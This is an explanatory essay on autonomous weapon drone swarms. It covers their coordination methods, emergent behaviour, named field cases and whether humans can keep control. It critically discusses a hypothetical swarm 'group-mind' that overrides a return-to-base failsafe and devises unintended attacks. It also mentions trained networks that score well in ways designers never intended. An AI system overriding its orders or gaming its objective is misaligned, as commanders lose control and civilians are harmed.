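# Autonomous weapon swarms: unpredictability, human control and public trust

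## What a weapon swarm is and the argument that it cannot be controlled

A weapon swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another towards a common goal and that people direct as a group rather than individually. Armed forces want swarms partly because they could need fewer personnel. Even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times, reprinted from The Economist. If one operator could direct many drones while the drones divided the work among themselves, a few soldiers could search a large area or overwhelm an air defence battery. The swarm could also keep operating after losing some drones or its radio link.

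The same arrangement worries some governments and campaigners because no person decides what each drone does. Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes the chair of the 2016 talks, who wrote that with swarms "it would be unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained". Meaningful human control is the contested standard that people must have enough understanding and influence to be held responsible for each use of force.

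### What counts as a swarm

Experts have not agreed on a definition of a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli define it as robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively, and they report that some specialists would call two robots a swarm while others want at least 40. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) defines a swarm by communication and coordination within the group, and she suggests the term "proto-swarm" for an attack by many drones that lack them.

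Autonomy is a separate property from swarming. A lone drone can select its own target, and a swarm may only divide up targets that a person has already picked. A weapon is autonomous in some function when software performs that function without a person's input at the time. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (NPR, 2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone firm The Fourth Law, names three such functions: navigating, choosing a target and flying to it. His firm's Lupynis drone carries a module that takes over for the last 500 metres. The CCW talks mainly concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but many real cases are harder to classify. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame, writing in Salon in 2026, describes a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians. Human operators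 chose the station, and onboard software picked the final aim point.

A large number of drones does not make a swarm either. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show, then a world record, and an external computer controlled them all. Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed attack drones are salvos, in which each drone generally follows an assigned route. Artem Veselov, in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), finds no public evidence that Shaheds redistribute targets among themselves after losses. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot normally steers through an onboard camera. Those drones did not work as a collective, and Veselov credits the result to eighteen months of planning.

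A useful test for a swarm is what happens when one drone goes down. In a swarm another drone takes over its target, whereas in a salvo the target goes unattacked. An observer usually cannot tell which they are watching, because drones that follow synchronised plans can look just like drones that exchange messages. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli concede that it is hard to distinguish a swarm from a large group of machines that ignore one another without knowing the algorithms. Most public knowledge about particular swarms therefore comes from the people who build or buy them.

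### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) orders the options from most to least centralised. Suppose twelve drones have to attack four radar vehicles.

Under **centralised control**, every drone sends what it detects to one planner, which may be one of the drones, and the planner assigns each drone a vehicle. This tends to produce a good-enough plan quickly, and people can predict much of the group's behaviour. However, it requires heavy radio traffic and creates a single point of failure. Designers can reduce the second problem with a rule for replacing a lost planner, such as having the drone with the lowest tail number take over, but the replacement must carry the necessary equipment.

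Under **hierarchical control**, the twelve drones might form three squads, each with a leader that passes instructions down. The leaders can react to what happens near them and keep their squads working when long-range links fail. But each added layer delays orders, and losing a leader still disrupts the squad.

**Coordination by consensus** has no planner. In an auction, for instance, each drone calculates a bid for each vehicle from its distance and payload and broadcasts it, and the best bid wins the task. If a drone drops out, the others can rerun the auction. This method needs less bandwidth than a central planner and has no single point of failure. But each bid is based on local information, and the operator learns the final division of labour afterwards.

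In **emergent coordination**, drones send each other no direct messages. Each drone reacts to its neighbours or to changes in its surroundings, as a fish in a shoal does. For example, it might head for the nearest vehicle that fewer than three drones are approaching. This leaves an enemy no messages between drones to jam, and very simple machines can produce complicated results. But the drones may need several rounds of adjustment to reach a good arrangement, and Scharre warns that specific actions "would not necessarily be predictable in advance".

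Many roboticists would reserve the word "swarm" for the consensus and emergent types, as Verbruggen notes, but policy debates usually include all four. The features that help a swarm survive jamming and losses tend to make its behaviour harder to predict. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare several designs on resilience, predictability, openness to human influence, speed and sophistication, and no design ranks best on every criterion. The rankings are their own relative judgements, not measurements. They find a partial exception to the trade-off between resilience and predictability, in which engineers load every drone with a fixed library of behaviours and the operator picks one for the whole group. This removes the central planner and keeps behaviour fairly predictable until the drones meet a situation that the library does not cover. Real systems can also mix methods, using consensus to share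 data and a leader to choose the route.

### Swarms in tests and in the field

Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, is at the simplest end of the range. Crews can fire it in salvoes in which the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second the next, and so on. This rule does little more than prevent missiles from duplicating each other's attacks. Russia's V2U attack drone uses a similar order of priority, though a drone that loses sight of the one ahead can move out of turn and take its followers with it.

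The best-known test came in October 2016, when three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The US Department of Defense announced that the drones had shown collective decision-making, and William Roper, whose Pentagon office ran the project, said that "the swarm has no leader", according to The Express Tribune. He also said that every drone communicated with every other, which would place Perdix nearest to consensus. The claim of collective decision-making is more believable because planners had asked for a flight plan for each drone but had to think in terms of a box of airspace instead, since the drones worked out their paths in the air. However, this was a surveillance exercise on a test range, and the description came from the developer.

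DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to use about 250 air and ground robots in city terrain in its Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET). The programme explored giving the robots broad orders such as "secure perimeter" and letting them work out the details together. An expert who spoke to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli in October 2019 thought that people were still a long way from directing that many robots intuitively.

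Israel is often credited with the first combat swarm, which it used in Gaza in 2021 to find Hamas groups that were firing rockets. The Straits Times adds that it is unclear how those drones communicated. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell which of the four types of swarm it was, or whether it was a swarm at all.

In Ukraine, the Lviv company Sine Engineering makes Pasika, a system that lets FPV drones navigate to an area on their own and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator orders them to strike targets he or she has identified. Swarmer, another Ukrainian firm, reportedly had its first success in September 2025, with a single operator controlling one scout and two bombers. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers engage it automatically. The company says it has tested groups of up to 25. The American firm Auterion describes a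 comparable function in its Nemyx software, in which drones attack targets in order of priority and, if one is lost, another takes over its target.

Fink and Westlake (2026), who acknowledge that they develop such systems, state in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, with an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision. They don't say how many drones flew on each mission or what those drones coordinated, and "supported" could cover a single drone that used the software to navigate.

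Official descriptions of everyday use are more modest. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system for cargo flights in which software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The operator switches between drones with a click and flies each by hand in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its monthly deliveries this way, but the system barely meets the definition of a swarm given above.

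How far these systems are from a large leaderless swarm depends partly on how one defines a swarm. *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025) uses a very strict definition that excludes leader-follower groups and any arrangement in which one person simply operates many drones, and it reports no evidence of true swarming anywhere. Bates and Quick both run firms in distributed systems, the technology that they want the Pentagon to buy. Veselov is less strict and sees elements of real swarm behaviour in Swarmer's product, but he too describes combat use as tactical, with groups of three, eight or perhaps 25 drones rather than hundreds. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that link them are hard to scale up. Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front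 in March 2026, but the number of drones does not show whether they coordinated.

Forecasts in this field deserve little trust, whether they predict fast or slow progress. In 2019 Verbruggen thought operational military swarms were still a few decades away. On a loose definition, they arrived in about six years. But these swarms are small, and in the better-documented cases a person still picks or confirms the target. The published descriptions contain nothing resembling emergent coordination at scale.

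### The argument against control

The case against swarms mostly concerns the systems that may come next. Verbruggen's review of the engineering literature supplies much of its material, and it has four premises:

1. Nobody programs a swarm's group behaviour as such.
2. Nobody can foresee that behaviour well enough in war.
3. People cannot correct it in time after launch.
4. Technical limits and tests do not make up for this.

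Therefore no military can truthfully promise that a swarm will stay under control.

Premise 1 is based on emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from interactions among the drones and their surroundings and is not written into any single drone. Engineers write rules for individual machines, and Verbruggen describes how they typically get the group behaviour they want by changing the rules slightly and rerunning the experiment many times. Premise 2 builds on this. It is usually hard to tell which individual rule leads to which collective pattern, and most trials take place in simulations or laboratories, without the noise and weather that cause much of the unpredictability.

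For premise 3 she cites researchers who suspect that an emergent swarm may be difficult to steer once it is running, or even to call off when it does something dangerous. An operator cannot count on reliable contact with every drone. Premise 4 rests on a gap in verification and validation, the work of checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification serves its purpose. Engineers can check each drone, but those checks do not establish how the group will behave. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further by claiming that the collective behaviour of swarms cannot be verified at all, so using them may breach international law. Verbruggen is more careful. She calls verification "not fundamentally impossible" and says researchers are still working on the problem. The difference matters because, if verification is merely immature, premise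 4 is true now but could become false.

The conclusion that a swarm cannot be controlled needs premises 2, 3 and 4 to be true together, of the same swarm on the same mission. A commander who could foresee the swarm's behaviour well enough would have little need to correct it, and one who could always correct it in time could tolerate some surprises. If foresight and correction both failed, a limit that held whatever the drones did inside it might still be enough. Premise 1 is only a reason to expect premise 2. It proves little alone, since a pattern that nobody wrote down can still be regular.

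The argument also depends on what "control" means. Verbruggen uses the word for the extent of human influence on a mission's outcome. People can exert that influence by designing the swarm, setting limits before launch and intervening later. If control instead meant commanding every movement of each drone, the argument would be trivially true, because swarms are meant to spare people that work. Under Verbruggen's definition, three drones that attack a target their operator has found could be controllable even if several hundred that coordinate by watching one another are not. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli accept that coordination among machines may mean a loss of human control in some circumstances, but they deny that swarming makes it inevitable. The argument covers every swarm, but its evidence comes mainly from emergent swarms.

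Engineering alone cannot determine whether the public would believe a true promise of human control. When the Pentagon publicised the Perdix drones in 2017, Military Embedded Systems reported Roper's assurance that humans would always be in the loop. He also described the drones as "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain". Both statements may have been sincere, but listeners without access to the software could not check the assurance, and his vivid description of the drones gave them a reason to doubt it.

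## Emergent behaviour and how simple rules produce it

Premise 1 is that nobody programs a swarm's group behaviour as such, even though engineers install all the software on every drone. The classic demonstration that this is possible comes from computer animation, where a programmer wanted to show a flock of birds without plotting a path for each one.

### Reynolds's flocking rules

Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules. From highest to lowest priority, they are:

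1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Try to match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
3. Try to stay close to nearby flockmates.

The rules don't specify a leader, a route or a shape for the flock. Each boid reacts only to the boids near it, yet many people who watched the animation immediately recognised a flock. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes these rules as the skeleton of the logic behind drone swarms.

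The second rule also supports the first, because a boid that matches its neighbours' velocity is unlikely to hit them soon. But the list leaves out two details that Reynolds considered important: how the program combines the rules when they conflict, and how close a flockmate must be to count as "nearby". Two swarms that follow the same three rules could move quite differently if these details differ.

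Reynolds did not know how a simulation would proceed from the rules he had written. He enjoyed the pleasant surprises, but as deadlines approached he spent a lot of time on "uncooperative flocks" that did not move as he intended. Engineers face the same mixture of wanted and unwanted emergence. A designer may want a flock to part around a tower and close up again behind it, but not want half the flock to wander off afterwards. The same rules can produce both outcomes, so the problem may not be a faulty line of code that the designer can delete.

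### The Vicsek model

Eight years later a group of physicists reduced flocking to a single rule and measured the result. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995), in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated particles that move at constant speed across a flat square. At each step, every particle takes the average heading of all the particles within a fixed radius, including itself, and adds a random error:

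$$\theta_i(t+1) = \langle\theta(t)\rangle_r + \Delta\theta$$

The computer picks the error Δθ at random between −η/2 and +η/2, where η is the noise in radians. At zero noise, each particle moves in exactly the average direction, and at 2π, a full circle, its direction is random regardless of the average. In a real drone, noise would correspond to things like gusts of wind and sensor errors.

To measure how well the group is aligned, Vicsek and colleagues use an order parameter, a single number that describes the state of the whole group:

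$$v_a = \frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_i\right|$$

Here N is the number of particles and v is their speed. The formula adds the velocities as arrows, then divides the length of the total by the length it would have if every arrow pointed the same way. The result is 1 when all particles share a heading and close to 0 when their headings are random.

Suppose four drones fly at speed 1, two heading north and two heading east. Their velocities add up to a vector 2 units north and 2 units east, which has length √8, or about 2.83. Dividing by 4 gives an order parameter of 0.71. If all four are within range of one another and there is no noise, each drone turns north-east at the next step, although nobody told the group to fly that way, and the order parameter rises to 1.

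If two drones fly north and two fly south, however, their headings cancel and there is no average to adopt. Even a one-line rule can have a case that its designers overlooked. *Comment on "Novel type of phase transition"* identifies this gap and finds that it is more likely to matter when particles are sparse or noise is high. It suggests several repairs, such as having the particle keep its old heading.

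The most important result for swarms is that a modest change in conditions can switch the whole group between order and disorder. In one simulation, 300 particles with very low noise (0.1) in a square 25 sensing radii wide formed separate clusters that moved in different directions. In a square 5 radii wide, the same number of particles with the same noise all moved in the same direction. The rule had not changed, but each particle had many more neighbours to copy.

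Noise has a similar threshold. At a density of 0.4 particles per unit of area, Vicsek and colleagues estimated that order disappears in a very large group when noise reaches 2.9, which allows random errors in heading of up to 83 degrees to either side. Just below this threshold, order is proportional to (2.9 − η) to the power 0.45, where η is the noise. If that formula holds over the range, increasing the noise by a tenth, from 2.61 to 2.87, removes nearly two-thirds of the remaining order. The same increase far below the threshold would have little effect on order. By analogy, a swarm that holds together in tests could break up on a windier day, or after losses leave the survivors too far apart.

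Engineers cannot simply look up the threshold and stay below it, because it differs between versions of the model. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Identifying Phase Transitions* places the switch near a noise of 1 in a version with 3,000 particles and different settings. *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models* shows that how the switch happens also depends on how noise enters the system, whereas Vicsek and colleagues thought that order faded continuously to zero. It can matter, for instance, whether a drone misreads its neighbours or reads them correctly and then steers badly. Tests are also least informative close to the threshold, where Vicsek and colleagues found slow convergence and large fluctuations in their biggest groups.

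The particles are points with no targets and no enemy, so none of these numbers applies directly to a weapon. *Interplay of sync and swarm* (2025) credits the model with being the first to handle large groups and yield quantitative statistics. Those statistics count against a simple reading of premise 1, because anyone who knows the noise and density can forecast the group's alignment quite well, even though nobody programmed it. They cannot forecast the direction in the same way, because the group settles on one spontaneously.

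### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use "emergence" in two senses. A pattern is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rules and circumstances of its parts, but only by working through the interactions step by step, as a simulation does. It is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it even with complete knowledge of the parts and unlimited computing power. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is strongly emergent, and consciousness is the usual candidate.

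Engineers who talk about emergent behaviour in swarms mean weak emergence. Reynolds and Vicsek produced all their flocks with computer programs, and running the same program again with the same starting positions and random numbers would have produced the same flock.

Weak emergence can still produce many surprises. To predict what twelve drones will do over a town, an engineer would need to know the wind, every sensor reading and everything the enemy will do, and nobody has that information before launch. After the mission, investigators with good enough records could replay it and find out which interaction went wrong, whereas even perfect records would not explain a strongly emergent result.

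### Why nobody can check every case

Simulation cannot test a swarm's behaviour in every situation, because there are too many situations to simulate. Suppose a swarm has 100 drones, each of which can be in one of ten states, such as searching, circling or diving. Two drones have 10 × 10 joint states, three have 1,000, and the whole swarm has 10^100. A computer that checked a billion billion joint states per second would need about 10^82 seconds to check them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

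Checking the drones two at a time is easy by comparison. A hundred drones form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and each pair has 100 joint states, which makes 495,000 cases. But this would miss any fault that appears only with three or more drones, and emergent behaviour often involves many drones at once.

The figure of 10^100 is less alarming when compared with ordinary software, which also has too many possible states to check exhaustively. Forty-two bytes of computer memory, enough for a short sentence, can hold more than 10^100 different contents. Engineers test samples and treat similar cases alike, and sometimes they can prove that a property holds in every state without listing the states. If the drones are identical and only the number in each state matters, the count falls to about 4.3 trillion. That simplification rarely works for flocking, where it matters which drones are near which.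 The count means that testing a swarm will always leave gaps, but it is not evidence that those gaps contain dangerous behaviour.

### How one lost sighting can spread through a V2U group

A short rule could produce a group error in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly search for and select its own targets. According to The Straits Times, the drones' wing colours set the order of attack. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the second. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. The queue-jumping mentioned earlier starts when a drone loses sight of the one ahead.

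The V2U's software is not public, so the details here are only illustrative. Suppose red, orange, yellow and green drones approach vehicles A, B, C and D, listed from most to least important. Each drone waits for the one ahead to dive before it takes its turn.

1. Smoke hides the red drone from the orange one.
2. The orange drone's software treats the red drone as lost, so it dives at A, the red drone's target.
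3. The yellow drone registers the dive as its signal and attacks C. The green drone follows and attacks D.
4. The red drone, which was never in trouble, dives at A as well. Nothing attacks B.

Every drone has followed its instructions. A test with only the red and orange drones would reveal the double attack on A, but not that the green drone, which never lost sight of its predecessor, would also attack too early.

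The error spreads because each drone depends entirely on the one ahead. Vicsek's averaging rule is more forgiving. If nine drones fly north and a tenth turns east by mistake, the average heading of the ten shifts by only about 6 degrees. In a chain, the mistake passes down the line at full strength, and a longer chain has more places to break. Seven drones have six links, so if each link had an independent 5% chance of failing during an attack, at least one would fail in about 26% of attacks. (The 5% is invented, as nobody has published a real rate.)

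Outside evidence about how V2Us coordinate is patchy. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that they have flown in groups of two to around half a dozen. The article relies largely on Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us. He described seven that circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 before diving towards vehicles and people near a market. He said the colours helped the drones recognise one another and keep formation. Neither this article nor Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, which covers the same attack, mentions a colour-coded order of attack. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate did not address swarming.

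The drones may coordinate only by sight. Early V2Us carried a mobile-phone modem, but Beskrestnov later found some without one, according to the Ukrainian technology site Mezha. Salon reports that variants recovered in late 2025 had no external communications systems. The trade site iHLS, repeating another outlet, states that the drones coordinate by sight without direct radio links. If so, the V2U is a small example of emergent coordination, and no operator could correct a queue-jump once it began.

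Long War Journal suggests two possible reasons for the choice of a market as a target. The software may be unable to tell some civilian targets from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because soldiers use them. Either could lead a lone drone to make the same attack, so this would not be emergent behaviour.

### Learned rules and language models

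In all these examples a person wrote the rule that each drone follows, but machine learning can remove that step too. In one common method, simulated drones try out actions, a program scores the group's performance, and the training process adjusts a neural network until the scores improve. Each drone then runs a copy of the network. People choose the scoring system and the training scenarios, but nobody writes the individual rule, and an engineer who inspects the network's many numerical settings may learn little about what it will do. Premise 1 is then true of both the individual drone and the swarm. Training may also produce a network that scores well in a way its designers never intended.

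Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that many AI-enabled weapons are black boxes and stresses that machine learning systems can adapt in real time. Adapting could mean that a network with fixed settings reacts to a new situation, which engineers can replay in a simulator, or that a network changes its own settings in flight, which would be much harder to test. The V2U's reported training happens between flights. iHLS describes weekly software updates to improve target recognition, so last month's tests may have covered a different version.

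His main example is an attack that used learned targeting. About two years earlier, ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets, and said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The attack was alarming because no person chose who would be killed. But Kokhanovskyy claimed to know the outcome in advance, so the attack is poor evidence that groups of armed drones behave in unforeseen ways.

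The training that outsiders have reported for the V2U is also for skills a single drone could use, namely recognising targets and, according to Beskrestnov, dodging interceptors. It is much less clear whether any army has used learned coordination between drones in combat.

Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic identified Russian developers who had used its model Claude to create software for an autonomous swarm of strike drones. Using a language model to write software is different from letting it direct the drones in flight. Engineers can read, test and rerun code that a model writes before a mission. A model that issued orders during an attack could respond differently to small changes in the messages it received, and testers would have to examine the model itself.

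### Could armed drones devise their own tactics?

Michael Klare, an emeritus professor of peace and world-security studies, offers the most dramatic version of premise 1. In *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried*, Klare (2024) expects that armed drones will sooner or later communicate without human intervention and come up with "their own unscripted tactics". He imagines a commander who orders a swarm to destroy every radar and anti-aircraft battery within certain coordinates but does not specify how. The drones would work out a plan together, which might include steps the commander never intended, such as destroying civilian infrastructure or communications facilities used for nuclear weapons. Klare suggests that the "group-mind" might also override a failsafe, such as an order to return to base when the radio link fails.

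The first part of this warning is reasonable. Drones that assign targets by auction already produce plans that nobody has seen beforehand, and drones with learned rules could produce stranger ones. Broad orders add to the problem, because even a swarm with no will of its own could follow an order to attack "every radar" and hit the one at a civilian airport, unless someone had excluded it.

The second part requires more than weak emergence. The standard definition of emergent behaviour, which Klare quotes, does not imply that a group can cancel its own instructions. Vicsek's particles can cluster or scatter, but they can never speed up, because the rule fixes their speed. Drones with fixed rules could still fail to return to base if their designers ranked collision avoidance above the order to return, as Reynolds ranked it above everything else. In a dense crowd, they might spend so long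 dodging one another that they never got home. This would be just as dangerous as drones overriding their orders, but engineers can look for it and change the ranking.

Klare also cites the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in 2021 of "untested complexities of interaction between AI-enabled and autonomous weapon systems". He adds in brackets that this means emergent behaviours, but the commission's words could equally describe rival armies' weapons reacting to each other. That is a serious risk, but it can arise even if neither side has a swarm.

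One reply to Klare is that most swarms in use do something much simpler. He concedes this about the American programmes of early 2024, most of which paired drones with crewed vehicles under human commanders. The Ukrainian systems described earlier mainly share out targets that an operator has picked. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that the Russian state arms group Rostec claims something similar for its Supercam drones, which it says divide up targets and set the order of attack after an operator has confirmed the targets. Nobody has independently verified this. Premise 1 is mostly false for these systems. When engineers write a rule that another drone takes over a lost drone's target, they are programming the group's behaviour directly.

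Test swarms are also still small. In 2026 the British Army completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones, according to Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* argues that a focus on collectively intelligent swarms overlooks simpler gains, such as planning software that lets one operator direct tens of long-range drones. If armies agree, they will have less reason to build the kind of swarm Klare fears. Klare's warning, however, was about future swarms rather than current ones.

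The other reply is that engineers can design for emergence. In February 2014 Vicsek's own team flew ten quadcopters as a flock outside Budapest, as Yong (2014) reported in *A Bird-Like Flock of Autonomous Drones*. The drones shared information by radio and calculated their own paths without central control, and they could hold a formation or follow a leader, as their designers intended. Karthik Dantu, a roboticist who did not work on a later flock of this kind, told Wired that in it "each agent is doing its own thing, and yet some mass behavior emerges" (republished by the University at Buffalo, 2018).

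Smithsonian Magazine's *These Drones Flock (Almost) Like Birds* describes five years of trial and error to get ten drones to follow three basic rules. *The calm before the swarm*, a primer on the technology, calls swarm behaviours difficult to design and warns that laboratory results are far ahead of what swarms can do in uncontrolled environments. Trial and error can show that the wanted behaviour appears under the conditions engineers try. It is weaker evidence that unwanted behaviour won't appear under other conditions, such as jamming or gunfire, which the ten drones did not face when they flew outside Budapest.

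## Predictability and what must be foreseen by whom

Premise 2 is that nobody can foresee a swarm's behaviour well enough in war. Whether this is true depends on who is trying to foresee what. A commander deciding whether to launch a swarm mostly needs to know who could get hurt, and may not need to know which way each drone will fly.

### What "predictable" can mean

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is the extent to which a system performs in use as it did in testing or on earlier missions. Operational predictability is the extent to which people can anticipate its individual actions. A drone that recognises tanks in 90% of attempts, both on the test range and at the front, is technically predictable, but its operator may still not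 know which tank it will attack or what route it will take.

Reliability differs from predictability in that it is how often a system does what its specification requires. A drone that finds its target on only half its flights, in both tests and combat, is technically predictable but unreliable. A swarm could destroy every assigned target on every mission without its operator ever knowing beforehand which drone would attack which target. That swarm would be reliable but, in this respect, operationally unpredictable.

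Holland Michel also discusses understandability, which is how well a person can grasp how a system works and why it acts as it does. A person can understand a system without being able to predict it, or the reverse. Anyone can understand Vicsek's one-line rule, but nobody can work out from it which way the flock will fly. An operator who has watched a neural network on thousands of flights might predict well what it will do without being able to explain why.

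Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons policy, argues in a podcast that users who do not understand a system well enough will lose the ability to predict what it does. The argument is most convincing when conditions change, because a good track record only supports forecasts about similar conditions. But someone who knows that a network recognises lorries partly by their shadows can guess that it will recognise them less reliably on an overcast day.

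Conditions change constantly in war, partly because the enemy changes them on purpose. UNIDIR (2021) warns that autonomous systems cannot always perform as well in the field as in tests, and that some of their failures are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that predictability also depends on the surroundings and on how well the user understands the system, so it is neither static nor universally measurable. A swarm that its engineers can predict over open fields could be unpredictable to a tired operator over a town, so a manufacturer cannot certify a swarm as predictable the way it might certify a battery's capacity.

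### Who has to foresee what

Engineers need to know how the swarm will behave across the conditions it might meet, including those in which it will stop working. They rarely need to know one drone's exact path. Air traffic planners need to know where the swarm as a whole will be, which is why a box of airspace was enough for the planners of the Perdix test.

The law largely determines what a commander needs to foresee. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, observes that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. The ICRC concludes that before launch, commanders must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active, and allow for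 reasonably foreseeable changes between launch and strike. A commander therefore has to know all the strikes that could happen, though not which one will. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints that keep the number of potential outcomes small.

Civilians need to know how to stay out of danger, for instance which roads to avoid. The people near the market in Velykyi Burluk had no way of knowing what the V2Us' software would treat as a target.

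Armies, however, want the enemy to foresee as little as possible. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) calls exploiting a system's predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking". If the enemy learned that a swarm always attacks the nearest vehicle with a running engine, they could use an old van to lure it away or towards a hospital. Making a swarm more predictable is therefore not always an improvement, because the information that would help civilians avoid it would also help the enemy manipulate it.

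### A landmine, a soldier and a swarm in a box

Few weapons are easier to understand or predict technically than a landmine. It explodes when something presses on it, and the soldier who buried it knows where it is. But he cannot foresee who will step on it, or when, and it will kill a farmer as readily as an enemy soldier. The ICRC classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons and recounts that states first responded to their indiscriminate effects with restrictions and precautions, and later with a full prohibition on anti-personnel mines. Several major military powers have never accepted that prohibition. The users of a swarm might likewise be unable to foresee whom it would harm, even if its engineers could predict its every movement.

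A trained soldier is the reverse case. No commander can predict what a soldier will do in every minute of a patrol, yet armies send soldiers on patrol anyway, partly because a soldier can judge a situation as it arises and answer for that judgement afterwards. Scharre recalls that on 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Doctrine required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack, and a more predictable officer would have done so. Petrov reported a malfunction instead, because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him. He was right, as the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

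Soldiers also commit atrocities, so their unpredictability is not always welcome. But people can reasonably trust someone whose actions they cannot foresee if they have other grounds for trust, such as that person's training, common sense and accountability. A swarm can have something like training, but it lacks the other two.

Suppose twelve drones search a square of open sea for enemy warships for an hour. Nobody can foresee their paths. If the drones cannot leave the square and the only ships inside it are enemy warships, this hardly matters, because the commander can foresee everything the drones might hit. Premise 2 is true of the paths but false of the targets. If she sends the same drones to search a square of a town, people will walk in and out of it and she will no longer know what is inside.

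The attack near Bakhmut is an intermediate case between the sea and the town. The drone maker's forecast that everything there would die described the area rather than the people in it. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the ICRC stresses that a person's status can change rapidly before a strike. Correctly forecasting that everyone in an area will die is therefore no defence for killing a soldier who is surrendering.

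The operators of the drone that killed three civilians at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had programmed it to destroy propane tanks, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true, and it makes the deaths harder to fit into laws that depend on intent. But anyone who sends an explosive drone to a petrol station can foresee that people nearby may die, even without knowing who they are.

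### Why averages mislead

A forecast of the right outcome can still mislead if it gives only an average. Suppose each drone in a swarm of 100 has a one-in-1,000 chance per sortie of attacking something it should not. The expected number of wrong attacks per sortie is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

If the drones err independently, perhaps because individual cameras break, the chance of at least one wrong attack on a sortie is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The chance of two or more is below 0.5%. Suppose instead that every drone carries the same software fault, and that some rare condition triggers it on one sortie in 1,000. The average is still 0.1 wrong attacks per sortie, but when the fault is triggered, all 100 drones err at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

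| Over 1,000 sorties by 100 drones | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Expected sorties with a wrong attack | About 95 | 1 |
| Wrong attacks on such a sortie | Usually 1 | 100 |

Most real cases would lie between these extremes. If n drones each err with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two drones, the variance in the number of errors per sortie is:

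$$\text{Var} = np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

With independent errors, the correlation ρ is 0 and the variance is about 0.1. With a fully shared fault, ρ is 1 and the variance is about 10, a hundred times as large. In a swarm of 100, a correlation of 0.01 is enough to nearly double the variance from its value for independent errors. An army that reports only the average error rate leaves out the correlation, which determines whether the errors are likely to be scattered accidents or a massacre. The army may not know the correlation, because a long series of tests can easily miss a fault that appears once in 1,000 sorties.

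Backup equipment gives little protection against a shared fault. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which had 13 backup generators when an earthquake cut off its power in 2011. The tsunami that followed was more than 40 feet high. It went over the 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the generators. Drones in a swarm may likewise share recognition software, a map with a mistake, or a satellite signal faked by the enemy. If one drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the drone that takes over its task will probably do the same.

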